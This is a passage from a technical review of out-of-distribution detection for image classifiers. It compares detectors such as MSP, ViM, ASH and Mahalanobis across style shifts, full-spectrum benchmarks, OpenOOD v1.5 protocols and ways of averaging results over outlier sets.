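DeConf-C, the paper's own detector, uses a network trained to compute each logit as a class term divided by a term that all classes share. Its score is the largest class term.

All four detectors did worst when only the class changed. For DeConf-C, switching from photographs to line drawings raised AUROC on new classes by 27.6 points, while switching from known to new classes among the line drawings raised it by half a point. A threshold on its score would reject many line drawings of known classes before it rejected photographs of new ones. MSP, by contrast, had almost the same AUROC for new classes in photographs and known classes in line drawings.

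A weakness of this comparison is that it doesn't control for the size of the two changes. A dog drawn in a few strokes differs from a photograph of a dog in almost every pixel. The changes in style may have been larger than the changes in class.

### Comparing images at the same visual distance

Yang and colleagues tried to correct for the size of the change. Their new classes came from ImageNet-OOD, which shares its collection process with the ID images, and their new styles from ImageNet-R, which shows 200 known classes as paintings, toys, origami and so on. For every image, they measured the distance to the closest ImageNet-1K image, using features from a separate network trained without labels on other photographs. They divided each set into 100 groups of images at similar distances and computed the AUROC of each group for a ResNet-50 classifier. Finally, they fitted a line to each set:

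AUROC = α + β × distance

If only distance mattered, α would be the same for both sets. For the energy score, the 95% interval for α was 85.0% to 87.4% on ImageNet-R and 75.5% to 77.9% on ImageNet-OOD. The intervals also did not overlap for ViM or for ReAct, which caps unusually large features before computing the energy score, but they did overlap for MSP. At the same measured distance, the three newer detectors therefore responded more strongly to a known class in a new style than to a new class.

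The result depends on the network that measures distance. It was trained with MoCo-v2, which teaches a network to give similar features to cropped, recoloured and blurred copies of a picture. Such a network may underestimate changes of style. If it does, the ImageNet-R images in a group would actually be further away than their ImageNet-OOD counterparts. However, MSP was tested on the same groups, so this cannot easily explain why the newer detectors responded more to style, relative to class, than MSP did.

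Yang and colleagues also tested a photograph of an ostrich, which the ResNet-50 classified correctly with nearly 100% confidence. All the detectors scored it higher than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images. When they zoomed in on the bird, the classifier still predicted "ostrich" with 98% confidence, so under MSP the picture scored higher than 95.3% of the ImageNet-OOD images. That figure was only 83.7% under the energy score, 61.6% under ViM and 61.4% under ReAct. One picture can't establish the average effect, but it shows how far a score can move when neither the class nor the prediction changes.

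### Networks that have learned nothing

Another test uses networks with random parameters. These networks have not been trained on any data, so no image is in-distribution for them, and a detector that uses one should have an AUROC of 50% on every collection of images.

Yang and colleagues applied seven detectors to five randomly initialized ResNet-50 networks. The detectors scored near 50% on ImageNet-OOD, but they flagged blurred ImageNet images as outliers and gave noisy ones higher scores than ordinary photographs. Results were similar for two other convolutional architectures, except for ViM on one of them. Blur and noise evidently affect the scores even before the network has learned any classes.

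The test explains less about trained networks. Random networks also tended to give ImageNet-R images higher scores than ordinary photographs, whereas trained networks give them lower scores, so the reaction to artistic styles must come largely from training. The ImageNet-OOD result is more useful to benchmark builders. An outlier set that scores far from 50% on untrained networks must differ from the ID images in simple visual statistics, and this check requires no training.

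### Nine detectors on thirteen networks

The main experiment tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. Max-Logit, which Vaze and colleagues used, scores an image by its largest logit. Max-Cosine uses the largest cosine similarity between the image's features and any class's final-layer weights. ASH-B sets most features to zero and the rest to a single shared value before computing the score.

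The table shows AUROC averaged over the 13 networks. In the columns marked "restyled", ImageNet-R replaces the ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the outliers come from ImageNet-OOD.

| Detector | New classes, OpenImage-O | New classes, ImageNet-OOD | New classes, restyled | Failures, ImageNet-OOD | Failures, restyled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 48.0% | 86.9% | 76.1% |
| Max-Logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 40.4% | 84.1% | 68.9% |
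| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 38.9% | 83.1% | 66.4% |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8% | 80.7% | 36.3% | 84.8% | 71.5% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 35.9% | 82.5% | 67.1% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 46.2% | 81.0% | 71.7% |
| ReAct | 82.7% | 63.4% | 35.0% | 65.7% | 47.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0% | 64.8% | 37.8% | 65.9% | 58.4% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 76.0% | 59.3% | 36.9% | 55.0% | 52.7% |

On OpenImage-O, ASH-B beat MSP by 5.5 points and ViM beat it by 4.3. On ImageNet-OOD, ASH-B was 0.3 points behind MSP and ViM matched it. Max-Cosine had the largest gain over MSP on ImageNet-OOD, at 0.9 points. Detectors therefore appear to have improved since 2016 when tested on OpenImage-O, but hardly at all when tested on ImageNet-OOD.

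Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to style. Among the images on which each detector disagreed most with MSP, they found that ViM gave low scores to pictures that resemble textures and ASH-B to pictures that contain text. OpenImage-O has more such pictures than ImageNet-OOD. Their explanation is plausible but not conclusive, because the two sets also contain different classes. MSP also dropped by almost five points from OpenImage-O to ImageNet-OOD, which may be partly because ImageNet-OOD's classes are closer to the training classes. A page of text can also belong to a new class, in which case ASH-B is correct to reject it.

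The restyled column is stronger evidence because it compares restyled pictures of known classes directly with outlier photographs. Every detector was below 50%, so each usually gave the outlier photograph the higher score. With sketches of known classes as the ID set, MSP reached 46.4% and the others 26.3% to 41.8%. With corrupted photographs, the range was 39.7% to 55.5%, and MSP was again the highest.

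ReAct's poor averages may partly reflect settings that did not suit every network. Yang and colleagues used settings from the original papers for all 13 networks. *OpenOOD v1.5* instead chose each detector's settings on validation images, and ReAct beat MSP there by eight points on far-OOD images with a ResNet-50.

### Why Max-Logit wins one test and loses the other

On ImageNet-OOD, Max-Logit beat MSP by 0.7 points at new-class detection but lost by 2.8 points at failure detection, even though both tasks require the detector to reject the same outliers. Yang and colleagues explained this difference by splitting the ID images into those the classifier labels correctly and those it gets wrong.

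| Comparison, AUROC | MSP | Max-Logit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct ID images against outliers | 86.9% | 86.3% |
| Misclassified ID images against outliers | 54.7% | 61.8% |
| Correct ID images against misclassified ones | 86.4% | 77.7% |

New-class AUROC is an average of the first two rows, weighted by the classifier's accuracy a:

new-class AUROC = a × (correct against outliers) + (1 − a) × (misclassified against outliers)

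This gives 79.2% for MSP and 80.5% for Max-Logit at an accuracy of 76.2%, which is typical of a ResNet-50. Max-Logit loses about half a point on the correctly labelled images and gains 1.7 points on the misclassified ones.

Failure detection averages the first and third rows instead, because misclassified images now count with the outliers. The classifier gets about 11,900 of the 50,000 validation images wrong, and these join the 31,807 outliers. MSP reaches 86.8% and Max-Logit 84.0%. Max-Logit gives higher scores to ID images that the classifier gets wrong, which helps it in OOD detection but hurts it in failure detection.

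This is likely because many mistakes occur when two known classes have similar logits. Suppose a three-class network gives a hard-to-label known object the logits 10, 9.5 and 0, and an unknown object 5, 0 and 0. MSP is 62% for the known object and 99% for the unknown one, so it wrongly ranks the unknown object as more likely to be known. Max-Logit scores them 10 and 5, which is the right order for detecting new classes. But a system that acts on the classifier's answer may also need a warning about the first image, and Max-Logit's high score doesn't provide one.

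Yang and colleagues rightly call this the opposite of what failure detection needs. It is less obviously a fault in a tool that searches for new categories, since a misclassified cat still belongs to a known category. If a new-class test leaves out misclassified ID images, as Jaeger and colleagues recommend, only the first row remains and MSP is slightly better.

### Can sensitivity to style be useful?

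The argument for rejecting any shift is that classifiers also fail on unfamiliar styles, so flagging a strange drawing of a known class may prevent a wrong answer.

This cannot be the full explanation, because the detectors most sensitive to style do worse than MSP at failure detection when the test includes restyled images. On restyled images, MSP reached 76.1% and the next best detector, ASH-B, 71.7%. MSP also led on sketches, with 76.8% against 72.6% for the runners-up, and on corrupted photographs, with 80.8% against 76.9%.

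Yang and colleagues also set each detector's threshold so that it rejected 75% of ImageNet-OOD, then counted how many correctly labelled images it rejected too.

| Detector | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted | Restyled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 18.0% | 53.6% | 41.9% |
| Max-Logit | 17.8% | 65.6% | 58.7% |
| Energy | 19.3% | 67.4% | 61.2% |
| ReAct | 27.1% | 73.5% | 68.0% |
| ViM | 22.2% | 85.3% | 68.8% |
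| Mahalanobis | 59.0% | 91.7% | 80.2% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 57.8% | 92.3% | 83.1% |

Max-Logit and energy reject about as many ordinary photographs as MSP does, but they are more sensitive to style and so reject many more of the restyled pictures that the classifier labeled correctly. MSP also responds to style, but more selectively, because its score follows the classifier's confidence in its label.

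The argument still holds for owners, such as some hospitals, who want no answers on unfamiliar kinds of data, even correct ones. Failure detection does not cover this case because it treats every correct answer as worth keeping.

### How far scores fall in full-spectrum evaluation

*OpenOOD v1.5* added restyled images to a standard benchmark as images that detectors should accept. Its ordinary ImageNet-1K test uses 45,000 validation images as ID. The full-spectrum version adds three sets of ID images: 10,000 from ImageNet-C, drawn evenly from 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths; the 30,000 images of ImageNet-R; and the 10,000 images of ImageNet-V2, which are newly collected photographs of the same 1,000 classes. The outliers stay the same, so any change in AUROC comes from the added ID images.

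The table shows results for ResNet-50 classifiers. The full-spectrum figures for ASH, a family of methods that includes ASH-B, come from *Likelihood-Aware Semantic Alignment for Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023). GradNorm scores an image by the size of the gradients it produces in the network, and SHE compares the image's features with a stored pattern for each class.

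| Detector | Near-OOD, ordinary | Near-OOD, full-spectrum | Far-OOD, ordinary | Far-OOD, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASH | 78.2% | 60.5% | 95.7% | 86.8% |
| MSP | 76.0% | 60.8% | 85.2% | 72.3% |
| SHE | 73.8% | 61.2% | 90.9% | 83.0% |
| GradNorm | 73.0% | 62.7% | 90.3% | 83.5% |

Most detectors lost more than ten points on near-OOD images, and the order of these four reversed. MOS, which trains the network with classes sorted into broader groups, lost the least, falling from 72.9% to 66.2%.

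AUROC over the enlarged ID set is an average over its images, so the AUROC for the added images alone can be calculated. For MSP on near-OOD images, it is about 47%, slightly worse than guessing and close to the 48.0% that Yang and colleagues measured with other outliers.

The classifier's own mistakes could explain much of the decline. Its accuracy fell from 76.2% to 54.4% when the new images were added, so it labelled only about 35% of them correctly. A detector that scored every correctly labelled image above everything else and ordered the rest at random would be perfect at preventing wrong answers on known classes. Yet its AUROC would equal the classifier's accuracy plus half of the remainder, which is 88.1% in the ordinary test and 77.2% in the full-spectrum one, a loss of 11 points. MSP lost 15 points, so the classifier's mistakes could explain all but about four of them.

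The usual objection to rejecting restyled images, that it wastes the classifier's ability to generalise, applies only to images the classifier labels correctly. A benchmark could report these separately from the images it mislabels, to show whether a detector rejects correct predictions or incorrect ones.

Changing how the classifier trains helps more than changing the score. AugMix, which trains on blends of altered copies of each picture, raised SHE's near-OOD result from 61.2% to 69.7%, the best in *OpenOOD v1.5*. It also raised accuracy from 54.4% to 57.5%, while SHE's far-OOD result stayed at 83%. The altered copies may make the network less sensitive to some changes of style, which would explain this pattern by bringing restyled known classes closer to ordinary ones.

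### Generating images that differ in one respect

Existing image collections limit which combinations of class and style researchers can test. In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues generated images instead. They made "Near OoD" images, meant to look like the training images but show no known class, and "Shifted" images, meant to look different but still show a known class.

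This requires a number for each kind of similarity. For visual distance they compared the two images' features in several layers of a trained network. For a change of meaning they used the disagreement among several classifiers:

disagreement = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

Entropy measures how widely a prediction spreads over the classes. If one network gives "cat" a probability of 1 and another gives "dog" a probability of 1, their average prediction is split evenly and disagreement is 0.69. If both networks split their probability evenly between cat and dog, disagreement is zero, although each prediction is uncertain.

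An image generator then minimised one of two losses, where λ and κ set the weight of each part:

Near OoD loss = realism loss + λ × visual distance − κ × disagreement

Shifted loss = realism loss − λ × visual distance + κ × disagreement

For ImageNet, Mukhoti and colleagues kept images whose disagreement was between 0.4 and 0.8. To check the CIFAR-10 versions, they ran newly trained classifiers on the images. The classifiers mostly recovered the original labels of the Shifted images but not those of the Near OoD images.

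The Near OoD images were harder for strong models than most standard sets. With a large vision transformer, the best detector, an average over five networks, had an AUROC of 88.6% on them, compared with 95.8% on ImageNet-O and 98.6% on OpenImage-O. Species was even harder, at 77.3%, but more than half of the images that Bitterwolf and colleagues sampled from it showed known classes. The convolutional results are hard to trust because MSP with a ResNet-50 reached only 58.2% on OpenImage-O here, whereas Yang and colleagues measured 84.0%.

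The design has a deeper problem in how it defines meaning. If all the classifiers confidently mistake a fur seal for a sea lion, their disagreement is close to zero, so the method would discard the image as too similar to a known class. Images that cause such confident mistakes are among the most dangerous outliers. Many of the images the method keeps consist of patches of a known object in the wrong order. Mukhoti and colleagues argue that outliers need not look like real things, and point out that models rank similarly on their images and on standard sets. But those standard sets include Species and Textures, so the similar rankings are modest support.

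They also did not run the most relevant test, which is whether detectors accept the Shifted images. They used those images to measure calibration, the match between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. For the large vision transformer, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 22.8 points on Shifted ImageNet and 2.4 on ordinary images. MSP relies on the network's confidence, so it has little basis for flagging a restyled image that the network gets confidently wrong. These images could therefore be a hard test of failure detection.

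### Do these detectors measure novelty at all?

In a more radical criticism, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that better test sets cannot fix the problem, because training a classifier only on known classes does not teach it what separates them from everything else. Feature-based scores measure how unusual an image's features are, and logit-based scores measure uncertainty about which known label to choose. Neither measures the probability that the image comes from a new distribution.

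In their simplest demonstration, a ResNet-18 learned to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. When they then showed it dogs, the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%. Long and colleagues' theory predicts the same result.

Li and colleagues broke down the Mahalanobis score's errors on ImageNet classifiers by cause. They trained an "oracle", a linear model much like Long and colleagues' probe, and attributed its errors to information the network lacks. They also restricted the Mahalanobis score to the feature directions that best exposed a given outlier set. This raised its AUROC by more than ten points on average, which means that much of the information was present but obscured by irrelevant features. However, the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist, so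 the right directions can't be chosen without knowing the outliers.

Logit scores have a different weakness. Some ImageNet photographs show several known classes, so a classifier's uncertainty about the label is reasonable. When Li and colleagues used only these photographs as the ID set, AUROC against ImageNet-OOD was around 60%. Their example of the opposite case, outliers that produce no uncertainty, is weaker. Logit scores were close to chance on the "striped" images in Textures, but many of those images show zebras, a known class.

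They also consider the usual remedies:

- **Outlier exposure** helped with most new classes for a CIFAR-10 classifier, but reduced its accuracy on known classes in altered images by more than ten points.
- **An extra "unknown" class** worked only for outliers like those in training. A network that learned keyboards and porcupines as known classes, with cups and skyscrapers as unknowns, rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.
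- **Measuring the network's uncertainty about its own parameters** became less useful as ID data increased, because more data makes the parameters more certain without making outliers any less likely.

One way to detect outliers is to model the ID images and reject any image with low probability under that model, but a better model can make a worse detector. Li and colleagues make this objection with an example on a number line. ID values follow a bell curve around 0 and outliers one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Scoring values by the true ID density gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A wildly wrong model whose centre lies far to the left reaches 92.1%, because it ranks larger numbers as more likely to be outliers.

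In the same example, if the outliers lie around −2 instead, the true density still gives 85.5%, while the wrong model drops to 7.9%. Someone who does not know where outliers will appear has good reason to prefer the true density. Li and colleagues want methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, but that probability depends on what the other distribution looks like, so every detector has to assume something about it. Their argument therefore rules out a guarantee for all outliers, but it does not show that detectors are useless for the outliers a particular user expects.

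The claim that some errors are "irreducible" is also too strong. The oracle draws a flat boundary through the features of one layer, and a detector that used a curved boundary or other layers could in principle do better. *One Model, Many Behaviors* found that detectors using richer internal representations coped better with changes in how the network was trained, which suggests that the last layer lacks some useful information.

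### Larger and newer models

Much of the evidence that detectors favour style comes from older convolutional networks. Hsu and colleagues used a ResNet-34, Yang and colleagues used only convolutional networks, and the full-spectrum declines in the table are for ResNet-50. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tests 21 detectors on 56 models, but the models are all ResNet-50s trained with different recipes. Many detectors that worked well with the standard recipe did worse with others, so even results for one ResNet-50 may not hold for another trained differently.

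Pretraining on more data seems to help, though not reliably. *OpenOOD v1.5* compared three vision transformers of the same size. DINOv2, pretrained on unlabelled images and then given a final layer trained on ImageNet-1K, beat the ordinary supervised model in every comparison, including the full-spectrum ones. CLIP, used without further training, was clearly better on far-OOD images but not on near-OOD ones.

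In Lu and colleagues' full-spectrum tests with ImageNet-1K as ID, CLIP's plain similarity score reached only 58.1% on near-OOD images, no better than the ResNet-50 detectors. Their own method raised this to 78.2% by learning text prompts for the known classes and for outliers, using features near each class's centre and far from it. The published results are somewhat generous because they add a second score for near-OOD images but not for far-OOD ones, and a user cannot know which kind will arrive. With 200 known classes, the published AUROCs were 85.4% for near-OOD images and 91.0% for far-OOD ones. Using the second score for both gives 85.4% and 88.5%, and omitting it for both gives 82.4% and 91.0%. Either near-OOD result is still far above the 70.2% that the best competing method reached.

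The largest model in Li and colleagues' 2025 tests was DINOv2's ViT-G/14. For this model, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was still more than five points below 100%, and the best of six detectors scored well below the oracle. Separability improved slowly with model size. The tests measured how well detectors identified new classes but did not require the models to accept known classes in new styles, so they do not show whether a large model's detector still responds more to style than to class. Anyone who plans to use such a model can check this by collecting the restyled images that it labels correctly and counting how many its detector rejects.

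## Comparing detection methods under one protocol

A paper that proposes a new detector usually reports that it beats earlier ones. Readers can rarely check this by comparing papers, because each team chooses its own classifier, outlier sets and tuning method. *OpenOOD v1.5* surveyed the test settings of more than 100 recent papers from leading machine-learning conferences and found no consistent pattern. Published in 2023, it extends *OpenOOD*, the library Yang and colleagues used in 2022 to test 35 methods under shared rules.

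### The steps of a fair comparison

Version 1.5 has two benchmarks for full-spectrum evaluation and the four standard ones below. ImageNet-200 uses 200 of the ImageNet-1K classes and takes much less compute to run.

| ID dataset | Near-OOD sets | Far-OOD sets | Validation outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 1,000 Tiny-ImageNet images |
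| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 1,000 Tiny-ImageNet images |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | 1,763 OpenImage-O images |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | 1,763 OpenImage-O images |

A comparison on one of these benchmarks runs as follows:

1. Fix the ID data and the classifiers. For the three smaller benchmarks, the team trained a ResNet-18 three times. For ImageNet-1K, they took a public ResNet-50 and tested it once.
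2. Sort the outlier sets into a near group and a far group.
3. Reserve validation images: 1,000 ID images for CIFAR or 5,000 for ImageNet-1K, plus outliers whose classes do not appear in the test.
4. Try several values for each detector's settings and keep those with the highest AUROC on the validation images.
5. Score the test images and compute FPR@95, AUROC and AUPR for each outlier set.
6. Average the results within each group, and report them with the classifier's accuracy and the variation between training runs.

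All post-hoc detectors use the same trained networks, so differences between their results cannot come from differences in training. Methods that retrain the classifier produce different networks, so a comparison should also report their classification accuracy. Most of these methods lower accuracy by less than one point, but UDG, the grouping method from SC-OOD, reached only 68.1% on ImageNet-200, compared with 86.4% for ordinary training. The comparison should also include running time, since some detectors took orders of magnitude longer per batch than MSP.

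The validation outliers prevent authors from tuning on the test set. The multi-layer version of the Mahalanobis detector was originally tuned on test outliers. Under these rules, it reached an AUROC of 60.4% on CIFAR-10's near group, compared with 84.2% for the plain version.

However, the choice of validation outliers biases the tuning. The CIFAR outliers come from Tiny-ImageNet, which is also a near-OOD test set, while the ImageNet outliers come from OpenImage-O, a far-OOD test set. The ImageNet settings are therefore those that work best on fairly easy outliers, and a detector might do better on SSB-hard or NINCO with different settings. It is better to tune a detector on difficult outliers if it is expected to face them.

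The 2022 version classed OOD sets as near-OOD if they differed from the ID data only in class, and as far-OOD if they also differed obviously in appearance. Version 1.5 keeps a similar rule for CIFAR but groups the ImageNet sets by how hard they are to detect. Its finding that near-OOD detection remains harder is therefore informative only for CIFAR, since the ImageNet result follows from the grouping.

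### How the rules changed the results

Some methods ranked differently in the two versions. In the 2022 version, the k-nearest-neighbours detector had the highest AUROC on ImageNet's near group, at 80.8%, while MSP reached 69.3%. In version 1.5, MSP scored 76.0% and the k-nearest-neighbours detector 71.1%.

Both tests used a ResNet-50, but their near-OOD groups share no datasets. The first test's group consisted of Species, iNaturalist, ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O. Version 1.5 counts iNaturalist and OpenImage-O as far-OOD and leaves out the other two. ImageNet-O is also unfair to MSP, because its makers selected images on which a ResNet-50 was highly confident. Version 1.5 also corrected some errors in the code, which may account for part of the change.

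The conclusion about outlier exposure also changed. Yang and colleagues concluded in 2022 that extra training data "seems not necessary", because outlier exposure scored 76.4% on CIFAR-10's near group, ten points below MSP. But its training outliers were the whole Tiny-ImageNet training set, which contains CIFAR-10's classes. Version 1.5 replaced them with images from 597 ImageNet classes that overlap with neither CIFAR nor the test outliers, and outlier exposure rose to 94.8%, the highest of any method. The method helped mainly on test outliers that resembled its training outliers.

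Yang and colleagues had run each method only once, which they named as a weakness. In version 1.5, the standard deviation over three runs on CIFAR-10's near group was 0.25 points for MSP, 1.85 for ODIN and 2.40 for Mahalanobis, so a two-point lead for ODIN or Mahalanobis in a single run would mean little.

OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) is a public leaderboard that opened with version 1.5 in June 2023 and covers more than 35 methods and their combinations. The developers planned a second version that would add object detection, segmentation and text. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş, 2026) still used the version 1.5 splits.

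### No method wins everywhere

The table shows near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC for six post-hoc detectors in version 1.5. Relative Mahalanobis subtracts a second Mahalanobis score, computed from a single Gaussian fitted to all the training images, so that features that are unusual in general count for less.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near / far | ImageNet-200, near / far | ImageNet-1K, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
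| MSP | 88.0% / 90.7% | 83.3% / 90.1% | 76.0% / 85.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8% / 92.2% | 82.6% / 88.1% | 77.0% / 86.4% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 90.6% / 93.0% | 81.6% / 93.2% | 71.1% / 90.2% |
| ViM | 88.7% / 93.5% | 78.7% / 91.3% | 72.1% / 92.7% |
| ReAct | 87.1% / 90.4% | 81.9% / 92.3% | 77.4% / 93.7% |
| ASH | 75.3% / 78.5% | 82.4% / 93.9% | 78.2% / 95.7% |

ASH is the best post-hoc detector on ImageNet-1K and one of the worst on CIFAR-10, where it trails MSP by 12 points or more. The nearest-neighbour detector shows the opposite pattern. On ImageNet-200's near group, the only post-hoc method that beat MSP was MSP with the logits divided by a temperature, which scored 0.35 points higher.

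Methods that change training did best on the CIFAR datasets, and post-hoc methods did best on ImageNet-1K. The ImageNet-1K comparison is incomplete because several training methods needed too much compute to run on it and others had no working version for it.

### Averaging over sets or over images

A benchmark with several outlier sets needs a rule for combining them. The FPR@95 threshold depends only on the ID images, and AUROC compares every outlier with the same ID images. The result on all the outliers pooled together is therefore a weighted average of the results on the separate sets:

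pooled result = sum over sets of (images in the set / all outlier images) × (result on the set)

Averaging the scores from each test set gives every set the same weight, while pooling the images weights each set by its size. In ImageNet's near-OOD group, SSB-hard has 49,000 images and NINCO has 5,879, so SSB-hard's weight is 50% with averaging and 89% with pooling.

This can reverse a ranking. Rozumnyi and colleagues give the lowest FPR@95 that any of 21 detectors reached with each classifier. For two of their classifiers, the averages come out as follows:

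| Classifier | SSB-hard | NINCO | Average over sets | Average over images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-7B | 51.4% | 18.1% | 34.8% | 47.8% |
| SwinV2-B | 47.6% | 32.0% | 39.8% | 45.9% |

DINOv3-7B is five points better if the two sets are weighted equally, and SwinV2-B is two points better if all images are. *OpenOOD v1.5* averages over sets. That seems the better choice here, because an average over images would let the larger set decide the result, and that set is known to contain many ID objects. Neither average reflects how often a user will encounter each kind of outlier.

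Combining the near and far groups hides other differences. On ImageNet-1K, ViM has an average AUROC of 84.4% when all five outlier sets are weighted equally, about three points above MSP's 81.5%. But ViM is 7.5 points better on the far group and 3.9 points worse on the near group. Someone whose outliers are semantically similar to the known classes would choose the wrong detector if they relied on the combined average.

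### A mean or a spread

Even the average FPR on a single outlier set can be misleading. Suppose one detector accepts 25% of the images in each of 64 outlier classes, and another accepts every image in 16 of the classes and none in the other 48. Both have a mean FPR of 25%, but whether the second is a good choice or a terrible one depends on how often the user encounters those 16 classes.

Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend reporting the mean FPR along with a plot of how many of NINCO's 64 classes fall below each FPR. With one vision transformer, the largest logit had a better mean than MSP, but the plot showed that it beat MSP on the easier classes and not on the hardest. Their mean weights all classes equally, whereas Rozumnyi and colleagues weight all 5,879 images equally, so the two papers' NINCO figures measure different quantities.

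The detector with the best mean in the 2023 paper combined that vision transformer with the Mahalanobis score. It accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, 91% of the cat-faced spiders (which it confused with barn spiders), 73% of the chicken quesadillas and 69% of the plates of spaghetti bolognese. Each class contributes only 1/64 of the mean, so accepting nearly all the fur seals added about 1.5 points.

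A ConvNeXt classifier with the same score also had a good mean, but it rarely did better on the classes where the transformer failed, so using both would not have fixed most of these failures.

An average would hide a failure on plain images even more easily. If a detector accepted every black image, adding "black" as a 65th class would raise its mean false positive rate by at most 1.5 points, even though a covered lens could produce thousands of them in a row. NINCO therefore tests synthetic images separately, on a pass-or-fail basis.

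With a ConvNeXt pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the Mahalanobis score accepted all the black, white and grey images, but only 2.8% of the images in a broader single-colour test. MSP accepted no images in the four tests. Acceptance rates in the black and white tests were almost always 0% or 100%, probably because the 400 images in each test differ only in size and file format and get nearly the same score.

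The detectors that did best on photographs often failed the 17 tests on plain images. ViM, Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis each failed several tests with at least 21 of the 26 classifiers. A score based on the cosine similarity between an image's features and the class means failed several tests with only seven classifiers. The vision transformer with the best NINCO mean passed all 17 tests, so it is possible to do well on both photographs and plain images.

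### Rankings depend on the outlier set

Researchers noticed early that the ranking of detectors changes from one dataset to another. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compared MSP, ODIN and Mahalanobis on 16 pairs of ID and outlier sets built from small-image datasets and found that none was inherently better than the others. The method that performed best on a pair could also be outperformed on the same pair when there was less training data.

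They used simple artificial datasets to explain how this happens. As a small example, suppose each image has two features, and two known classes form round clouds centred on (−2, 0) and (2, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. About 95% of ID images lie within a squared distance of 6 from the nearer centre.

An outlier at (0, 0) has a squared distance of only 4, so the Mahalanobis score accepts it. The classifier gives each of the two classes a probability of 50%, the lowest possible MSP, so MSP rejects it. An outlier at (10, 0) has a squared distance of 64, so Mahalanobis rejects it, but MSP accepts it because the classifier gives the second class a probability of almost 100%. Which detector does better on a benchmark therefore depends on whether the benchmark's outliers lie between the known classes or beyond them.

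Even with more recent detectors, the best choice still depends on the outlier set. In September 2026, Rozumnyi and colleagues applied 21 detectors to EVA02-L, their most accurate classifier, and tested them on 15 outlier sets. Seven different detectors each had the lowest FPR@95 on at least one set.

| Detector | What it uses | Sets on which it was best |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis++ | Features scaled to unit length | OpenImage-O, COOD, ImageNet-O, Textures, NINCO, Fi-ImageNet-1k, pooled cleaned samples |
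| ViM | Features and logits | iNaturalist, SSB-hard |
| NECO | Features | SSB-easy, ImageNet-OOD |
| Mahalanobis | Features | Species |
| NAC | Features | ImageNet-1K-OOD |
| NNGuide | Features and logits | Places |
| Energy with ReAct | Logits after capping large features | 360OpenSet |

Mahalanobis++ performed best on seven sets, so it is a reasonable first choice for this classifier. That count overstates its lead, because the pooled set consists of images from 11 of the other sets and so is not an independent test.

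The winning method also depends on the metric. Five methods won at least one set by AUROC, compared with seven by FPR@95, and the winner differed between the two metrics on six of the 15 sets. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, the energy score and Mahalanobis had almost the same FPR@95 (67.2% and 66.7%) but different AUROCs (68.9% and 83.3%).

Chance can explain some of the changes in which detector ranks first. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, seven detectors were within two points of each other, and with 655 images the margin of error is almost four points. Rozumnyi and colleagues checked the effect of size by drawing 1,000 random samples of 655 images from each of the other sets. The ranking of the 21 detectors on a sample had an average correlation of at least 0.95 with the ranking on the full set. A small set can therefore separate good detectors from bad ones, but it may not identify the best. On sets with tens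 of thousands of images, chance has hardly any effect, and differences in which detector wins reflect the outliers themselves.

### Choosing the winner afterwards

Rozumnyi and colleagues wanted to know how hard each set is, so they reported the best result from 21 detectors on each one. These results overstate the performance a user would get, because a user has to choose a detector before seeing the outliers.

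Part of the overstatement is due to chance. If all 21 detectors were equally good and their errors were independent, a test on 655 images would make the luckiest one look about 3.5 points better than it is. The real effect must be smaller, because the detectors score the same images and tend to make the same errors.

The rest comes from picking the best detector after seeing the results, and it does not disappear in large sets. On ImageNet-1K-OOD, which has 50,000 images, NAC had the lowest FPR@95, at 48.2%. Relative Mahalanobis++, one of the two best detectors on Fi-ImageNet-1k, had about 53.0%. A user who had chosen it in advance would have accepted nearly five more outliers in every hundred than the published figure.

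A benchmark can avoid this by using the validation outliers to choose one detector and reporting its results on every test set. It could also choose the detector with the best average on all but one of the test sets, test it on the remaining set, and repeat this with each set held out in turn. The second method uses more varied outliers and would show whether success on known sets carries over to a new one.

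### The classifier matters as much as the detector

A detector's result also depends on the classifier whose outputs it uses. The table gives the FPR@95 that Rozumnyi and colleagues report on Fi-ImageNet-1k for seven detectors and four classifiers. ASH-S is another variant of ASH.

| Detector | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | DINOv3-7B | EVA02-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.8% | 78.3% | 80.2% | 70.5% |
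| Energy | 88.9% | 74.5% | 70.8% | 67.2% |
| Energy with ReAct | 96.9% | 78.5% | 71.1% | 66.7% |
| ASH-S | 86.4% | 95.7% | 94.2% | 87.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 91.0% | 69.2% | 93.0% | 66.7% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 82.3% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 65.0% |
| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 80.2% | 70.5% | 64.4% | 65.0% |

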